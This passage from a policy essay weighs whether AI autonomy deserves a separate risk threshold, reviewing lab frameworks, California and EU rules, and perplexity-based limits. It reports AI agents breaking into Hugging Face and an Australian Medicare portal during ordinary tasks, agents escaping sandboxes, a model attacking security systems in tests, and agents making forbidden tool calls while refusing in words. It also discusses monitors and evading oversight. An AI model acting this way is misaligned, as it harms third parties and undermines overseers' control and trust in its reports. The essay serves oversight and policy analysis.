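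The 2025 version has two thresholds for AI research. A model reaches one when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the other when it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. Reaching them calls for stronger security and a reviewed argument that the model is safe, both before large-scale internal use and before release.

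Google DeepMind also describes a more tentative approach to models that might undermine human control. It looks for situational awareness (whether a model can work out the details of its own deployment) and stealth (whether it can get around oversight). An agent can work unsupervised for days without either ability, so they are a poor measure of autonomy in general. They are closer to measuring whether a supervisor would notice a problem.

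### A cybersecurity rating that depends on working alone

OpenAI's 2025 framework has no binding threshold for long-range autonomy, but its Critical level for cybersecurity involves much of it. A model reaches that level if it can find and develop working "zero-day" exploits, which are attacks on flaws the software's makers don't yet know about, in many well-protected critical systems "without human intervention". It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. A model that could only advise human hackers, however well, would not qualify.

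On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for the forthcoming model that became GPT-6 Astra. It confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical in any category.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also took full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user account.

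These results are strong evidence of skill, but it is harder to judge how much they show about independence. OpenAI says Astra can do such work "without a person guiding each step", which is a weaker condition than "without human intervention". An expert who chooses the target, prepares the tools and restarts the model when it gets stuck has intervened without guiding each step. OpenAI's announcement doesn't report how often the experts stepped in. A cautious developer would probably give the model the higher rating anyway, since an attacker could supply the same help.

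The framework calls for a halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did halt some work, partly because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training after the incident and a longer hold on the largest planned run. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28, four days before it announced the Critical rating. In that announcement, it also judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

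Many of those safeguards deal with the model's own actions rather than with malicious users. From August 7, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra ran with tools. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. It also tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The hacking threshold thus led to much of the supervision one might want for any very capable agent, but only because Astra was good at hacking.

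OpenAI promised in August to revise the Preparedness Framework so that it covers training as well as deployment and better reflects the environments where future models will work. The company doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December. OpenAI's November 18 article *Managing frontier AI risk* outlines its safeguards from research to release.

### California and the European Union

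Lawmakers have mostly described harms and left it to developers to set levels of ability. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to one of several kinds of disaster. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

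- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- engaged in conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The help with weapons can consist entirely of content, while the unsupervised conduct is action. The word "meaningful" also affects what the definition covers. If an employee approved an agent's theft by clicking through a prompt without reading it, the company could hardly call that meaningful oversight, so the case would probably still fall under the definition. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet such laws, shortens the phrase to "autonomous conduct", which leaves open whether conduct approved by a careless click would still count as autonomous.

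California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework with thresholds they set themselves and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It doesn't specify how capable a model must be before a developer has to act, so a developer with a badly chosen autonomy threshold, or none, could comply as long as it published its approach and followed it.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess four risks, including loss of control. The Code describes this as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists possible sources such as self-replication, deception and the autonomous improvement of AI systems.

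Loss of control is different from autonomy. An agent that works alone for 11 days is still under control if its owner can stop it at any moment. A much less independent agent could be out of control if it had copied itself somewhere its owner couldn't reach. The Code's wording concerns who can notice and stop an agent, whereas SB 53's clause on unsupervised conduct concerns whether anybody was overseeing the agent at the time.

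Signatories must define tiers for these risks, and OpenAI did so in its governance framework, which OpenAI published on May 28, 2026. Its tiers for loss of control depend on a model's autonomy, its ability to deceive, and its potential to take unauthorised action:

| Tier | Ability to carry out work | Ability to avoid oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but below expert level | Deceives only in narrow situations and when strongly prompted |
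| 2 | Roughly equals a human expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades many kinds of test and can hide its reasoning from monitors |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works autonomously for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion |

Each tier requires both an ability to work and an ability to hide, though the two could develop separately. A model that matched a human expert over weeks of work but was easy to monitor would fit neither Tier 1 nor Tier 2. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. Still, they return some measure of general autonomy to the company's published rules, a year after OpenAI removed it from the binding part of the Preparedness Framework. The same document also brings back persuasion, under the name "harmful manipulation".

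The table below lists the main texts by developer and then by law.

| Text | Date | What it measures | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, model autonomy | December 2023 | Ability, from single instructed actions to self-replication or unaided AI research | No release above Medium; no further development above High |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement | April 2025 | Effect on the productivity and speed of AI research | High: tighter security. Critical: a halt until OpenAI specifies safeguards |
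| OpenAI, long-range autonomy | April 2025 | Ability to carry out a severely harmful sequence of actions undirected | No level of its own; a report on misalignment safeguards if a tracked category is High or Critical |
| OpenAI, autonomous replication and adaptation | April 2025 | Ability to survive, replicate and cause severe harm through crime | Promotion to a tracked category |
| OpenAI, Critical cybersecurity | April 2025; applied to Astra in September 2026 | Hacking skill without human intervention, or from a high-level goal alone | A halt until OpenAI specifies safeguards |
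| OpenAI, loss of control | May 2026 | Autonomy combined with deception and unauthorised action | No release unless safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level |
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | September 2023 | Autonomous replication and adaptation | Stronger safeguards, or a pause until they were ready |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 checkpoint | October 2024 | Software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours | More testing and faster preparation |
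| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 | March 2025 | Ability to automate entry-level AI research | A written case that the company has reduced misalignment risks |
| Anthropic, high-stakes misalignment | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Reliance, access, and moderate autonomy and subterfuge | Published analysis of the models' abilities, monitoring and risk |
| Anthropic, automated research | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Replacement of all research staff, or a doubled rate of AI progress | Extensive logging, alignment tests, security projects and outside review |
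| Google DeepMind, AI research | September 2025 | Accelerated AI progress, or automation of any AI research team | Stronger security and a reviewed safety argument |
| California, SB 53 | 2025 | Mass harm from unsupervised conduct, evasion of control or help with weapons | No fixed level of ability; developers must publish their own thresholds and report critical incidents |
| EU Code of Practice, loss of control | July 2025 | Whether people can still direct, modify or shut down a model | Signatories define tiers and must keep the risk acceptable |

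## The argument for a separate autonomy threshold

The case for giving autonomy a risk threshold of its own again has four premises:

1. Acting and conversing come apart, so a test of one can mislead about the other.
2. Autonomous action opens routes to severe harm that conversation doesn't.
3. Those routes need different safeguards.
4. Developers can define a dangerous level of autonomy and measure whether a system has reached it.

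If all four are true, autonomy alone should be able to trigger stronger safeguards, even for an agent that is poor at hacking, biology and AI research. If only the last is false, developers still need the safeguards but don't know when to introduce them.

### Separate tests for related abilities

Benchmark scores mostly rise together, so a critic has good reason to deny that acting and conversing are separate abilities. If one general ability explains all the scores, a threshold for general capability would identify dangerous agents, and a second threshold would only add paperwork.

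Related abilities can still deserve separate thresholds. Hacking and AI research both rely heavily on programming, but OpenAI tracks them separately because they lead to different harms. Acting and conversing also differ more in safety than in skill. Some agents made forbidden tool calls and then refused in words, so a developer who read only their replies would have rated them safer than they were. Developers also can't use a correlation between test scores to work out which tools a customer has connected.

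The premise is true in a modest form, because how well a model converses is decent evidence of how capable it will be as an agent but much weaker evidence of what it will do. This difference alone doesn't justify a separate autonomy threshold, because the case for one also depends on what harm an agent could do.

### A research task that ended in a government system

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI model was researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), the model reached parts of a Medicare statistics service that the government says were not public. The service gives researchers and journalists anonymous access to health statistics, and OpenAI says its model obtained only aggregate figures and the names of internal files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model had also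 written files to an internal server. Investigators were still looking into this in late September. Neither OpenAI nor the government had found evidence that the model accessed personal records.

Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) also describes the breach as part of a health research task. No user seems to have asked the agent to break in. A chatbot without tools, given the same question, might have offered an old figure or suggested where to look. A person would then have had to decide to break into the portal, which most people looking for a statistic would not do.

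Nobody at OpenAI noticed when the model reached four Australian government systems. *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the company found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI told the government on September 10, in an email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The delay angered officials at least as much as the breach did. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) describes them as furious.

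### Harm by talking

The direct damage in Australia was small, and chatbots have been accused of much worse. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) that eight US state attorneys general had sued the company that month, following Florida in June. They allege that ChatGPT, in its conversations, encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, while OpenAI presented it as safe. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". If even some of these allegations are true, ChatGPT has contributed to deaths through conversation alone.

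The premise requires only that action can do harm by a different route from conversation. It would be wrong to claim that action is more harmful. In the states' complaints, the alleged harm came about through a person the chatbot influenced. Some of those people, particularly the children, may have had little real chance to refuse, but a parent, friend or doctor might have noticed and stepped in. In the Australian case, only people with access to the model's logs or the government's servers could have stepped in.

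Conversation could also cause harm on the scale OpenAI calls severe, which starts at thousands of deaths. If a chatbot with a billion users contributed to one death per hundred thousand users, the total would be ten thousand. But that harm would build up over many conversations, and an attentive company could change the model partway through. An agent with access to the right systems might do comparable damage in one run, although none has come close.

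California has sued OpenAI, alleging that experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times and launched unauthorised cyberattacks, Katz (2026) reports in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The attorney general also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, according to Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. OpenAI's own *Introducing AI Futures* gives the Hugging Face incident as a reason to take seriously risks that "do not originate with malicious humans".

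### Whether autonomy only amplifies other dangers

A sceptic could accept all of this and reply that the danger in Australia came from the hacking. An agent that can only book restaurants does not threaten civilisation, however long it works alone. On this view, autonomy makes dangerous abilities more dangerous but is not dangerous by itself, so developers should set thresholds for those abilities instead.

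OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy more or less assumes that autonomy amplifies other dangers, because it refers to carrying out threats from other categories. Amplifying a danger can be reason enough for a threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the High level as capability that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". Similarly, oxygen doesn't burn, but it makes almost everything else burn faster, so hospitals control it separately instead of relying on rules about matches and bedding.

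Autonomy can also weaken the safeguards against other dangers. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI warns that a model with both hacking skill and long-range autonomy might get past sandboxes (sealed environments for running software) and monitoring, which could compromise the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk. A hacking score alone would understate this danger, because a model that needs a person's help at each step can't do much without that person noticing.

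It is harder to show that autonomy would be catastrophic without any specialised dangerous ability. An agent with ordinary office skills could commit fraud, delete records or repeat the same bad payment thousands of times. OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication allows for severe harm through crimes that need no tracked ability, but nobody seems to have described in detail how such crimes would cause thousands of deaths. The amplifier view is therefore mostly right about the worst outcomes. It supports a threshold that considers the system's other abilities and its access, rather than one that treats autonomy as catastrophic in itself.

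### Filters, permissions and trajectories

A chatbot's developer can do a lot by filtering replies before anyone reads them. With an agent, much of the harm may already have happened by the time there is a reply to filter. Its developer can also limit its permissions, or review its trajectory, which is the whole sequence of its actions and what came back from them. At the dental practice, the three methods would work roughly like this:

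| Safeguard | What it would do at the practice | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on replies | Block a message that reveals a patient's details | A lookup or an export that happened before the message |
| Limited permissions | Give the agent no tool for exporting the patient list | Misuse of the tools it does have, and ways around the limits |
| Review of whole trajectories | Spot a search of the list, followed by an export and an email to a competitor | Harm that is complete before the review |

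One might object that this is a difference of degree. A tool call is text, so a filter can check it as it checks a reply, and Claude Code's auto mode does something similar. Companies also look for patterns across many chats to catch malicious users. OpenAI says its safeguards against misuse can supplement those against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

The overlap is real, but it leaves a lot uncovered. Against malicious users, OpenAI proposes training models to refuse, monitoring for abuse and restricting access, including through identity checks. In Australia, the company had no malicious user to refuse, identify or ban. For misaligned models, OpenAI's measures include human approval of actions, logs that nobody can edit, fewer credentials and limits on internet access. OpenAI also accepts the defence that a model can't work alone, but that defence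 would make little sense against a malicious user, who could supply the missing direction.

Checking each call separately also misses harmful plans made of innocent steps. Reviewing the whole trajectory is better at finding those plans, but it only helps if it happens soon enough. In the Australian case, OpenAI took about two months to find the activity. Tighter permissions would have worked immediately, but an agent researching healthcare costs needs access to other people's websites, which is also how it reached the portal.

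Testing before release is a weaker substitute for any of these. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the company for treating good behaviour in tests as possible evidence of alignment, since a scheming model could misbehave so rarely that no test catches it. Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong in one run out of 10,000. The chance that 1,000 test runs reveal nothing is

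(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

If an agent fails seriously once in 10,000 runs, a million runs after release would include about a hundred serious failures. The same calculation applies to rare mistakes as well as to scheming, and it is a strong reason to review what agents do in use.

### Five criteria and a disputed demotion

OpenAI gives its most serious treatment, with binding thresholds, to abilities whose risks meet five criteria:

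- plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the ability to severe harm
- measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm
- severe: the path could lead to thousands of deaths or damage on a similar scale
- net new: nobody could have done it with the tools of 2021, at least not on that scale, at that cost or with that level of skill
- instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm immediately, or would have no feasible way to prevent or repair it

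When OpenAI moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to a research category in April 2025, it said their threat models were immature but didn't discuss each criterion. It added that both abilities could qualify later. In general, OpenAI puts an ability in a research category either because it can't yet measure the ability rigorously, or because the ability does no direct harm but could undermine safeguards. AI self-improvement kept its thresholds because OpenAI saw a distinct risk that AI abilities would accelerate in ways that are hard to track, and had separate tests for it.

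Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected strongly that spring. He argued that autonomy was already improving fast and that the risk existed even if a company needed more research to quantify it. He said OpenAI should have defined High and Critical levels anyway, judged them qualitatively for the time being, and treated a suspected High as a High. He also opposed preparing only for threats that the company can describe in detail, because a sufficiently capable system may find a route to harm that nobody listed.

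*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* was more favorable to the change, welcoming the research categories and finding the new structure more sensible than the old. But it pointed out that only hacking ability clearly triggered safeguards against a misaligned model, and that OpenAI hadn't made clear whether or when it would measure long-range autonomy. If OpenAI never measured that ability, its promise to promote it from the research categories later would mean very little.

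OpenAI's position was more defensible in 2025 than it is now, because the path from a routine task to an unauthorised break-in is no longer speculative. Severity remains unproven, and so does novelty, since human hackers were breaking into government websites long before 2021. An agent might add break-ins that cost almost nothing and that nobody intends.

Measurement is the harder problem. METR's time horizons are the obvious scale to use, but they become unreliable above about 16 hours. In the title of their November update, Kinniment and colleagues describe the abilities most relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure. Testers could still tell whether a model can do eight hours of work, but the leading models passed that point some time ago, so an eight-hour threshold would now apply to all of them. A threshold high enough to separate future models from today's would be beyond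 what the tests can measure.

Developers already use imprecise thresholds for other capabilities. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement is also hard to measure, and the company took precautions when it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. So OpenAI can't reasonably exclude autonomy just because the measurement would be rough. The more serious problem is that task length alone no longer identifies the dangerous agents.

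### Limiting permissions instead

If autonomy depends on deployment, perhaps developers should restrict what agents may do rather than what they are able to do. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face argue for a strict version of this in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They rank systems by how much control people hand over, from models whose output has no effect on what the program does next to what they call fully autonomous systems, which write and run new code beyond limits set in advance.

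Mitchell and colleagues consider values including safety, privacy and accuracy, and conclude that the risks to people rise as people cede control. In one of their examples, from 1980, computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared the warning systems and found the error. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to stop short of full autonomy and keep some human control, but they don't oppose all agents.

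An autonomy threshold has advantages over one based on ability. A company can look up which tools an agent has, but it has to estimate what the agent could do with them. Restrictions also work against ordinary incompetence, which dangerous-capability tests don't measure. However, the line at writing and running code is hard to apply to coding agents, which routinely do both. Whether they count as fully autonomous then depends on how firm their limits are, which a written rule doesn't settle.

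The same difficulty affects permissions in general. OpenAI's model entered the non-public parts of the Medicare service without permission. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its training sandbox. A permission written into a prompt works only if the agent follows it, and a permission enforced by software works only if the agent can't get around the software. So developers have to know something about an agent's ability before they can rely on permissions.

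Permissions can also change overnight. If models can already handle more autonomy than people give them, as Anthropic believes, a new default setting could bring a lot of unused ability into use at once. A developer that had never measured that ability would have trouble predicting the effects.

### One number for general capability

OpenAI's latest proposal would make the limit depend on general capability. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, set out the measure on November 22. According to Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, modern AI methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from a simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. Perplexity measures how well it does so. For a text of *N* tokens,

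loss = −(1/*N*) · Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens)

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Labs measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that labs agree on common limits and pass each one only after showing they have enough safeguards. Constantin reports that they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They didn't specify where that limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

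Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praises OpenAI for publishing its figures, gives Anthropic's own, and calls loss an excellent research tool. But a limit based on loss would not account for reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for doing them well. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, which are scores from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index.

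| Model | Pretraining loss | General capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses.

Kaplan's other two objections concern how labs would respond to a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), explains that a lab could very easily change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Labs would also have a reason to focus more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

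These objections matter even more for autonomy than for capability in general, because developers teach models much of their skill with tools after pretraining. As Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Over that period, OpenAI's models went from mostly answering questions to working for hours as coding agents. A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have distorted the comparison, and perplexity has improved a lot since GPT-5.3. Even so, a limit on perplexity could have allowed most of this shift toward agents.

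Caputo (2025) had already described this weakness in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warning that laws then in preparation were largely based on the assumption that AI would advance through bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to methods such as longer reasoning. Under California's SB 53, a model is "frontier" only if its developer used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train it. According to Faisal, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer.

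A perplexity limit might still be useful for slowing AI progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that openly available reasoning models with the same perplexity gained capability 52% as fast as the best openly available models did overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If this held for the leading labs, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it would hold, particularly once labs had nothing else left to improve. Halving the speed would be a considerable achievement, but a perplexity limit wouldn't identify which agents need closer supervision.

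Kaplan would add three measurements: general capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first would fix the problem with o3. None of them measures autonomy, although the evasion test is useful for judging whether a developer can rely on its monitoring. Even a perfect measure of general capability would give a model the same score whether it was in a chat window or had access to a company's bank account.

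### The version that survives

The 2023 argument for a single autonomy scale, with a top level at which development must stop, is no longer convincing. The scale's levels mixed different abilities, the worst outcomes depend mostly on skills other than autonomy, and the tests can't measure the levels that would now distinguish one leading model from another.

A more modest version of the argument applies the threshold to a whole system, including its tools and permissions. A system crosses the threshold when it can carry out long tasks without direction, has enough access that a mistake or a bad choice could do serious harm, and acts faster than anyone can check. The developer, or the company using the agent, would then have to reduce the access, require real approval for risky steps, or review trajectories quickly enough to intervene. Nobody would first need to show that the model was an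 expert hacker or could build a weapon. Anthropic's sabotage threshold is the nearest existing rule, but it covers only systems that could greatly raise the odds of a global catastrophe.

Two of the three conditions are fairly easy to check. A company can list what an agent has access to and compare the number of actions it takes with the time available to review them. If an agent takes 5,000 actions a day and a person needs ten seconds to review each one, reviewing a day's work takes about 14 hours. The remaining condition, ability, needs only a rough test, and developers can assume that the leading models pass it.

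OpenAI's healthcare research agent would probably have crossed this threshold in June, because it could reach outside systems and the company didn't discover what it had done until August. But the rule would have failed if OpenAI had judged the agent's access by its assignment, which was to look up public health statistics. That sounds harmless, and a reviewer might have approved it without considering what else the agent could reach over the internet.
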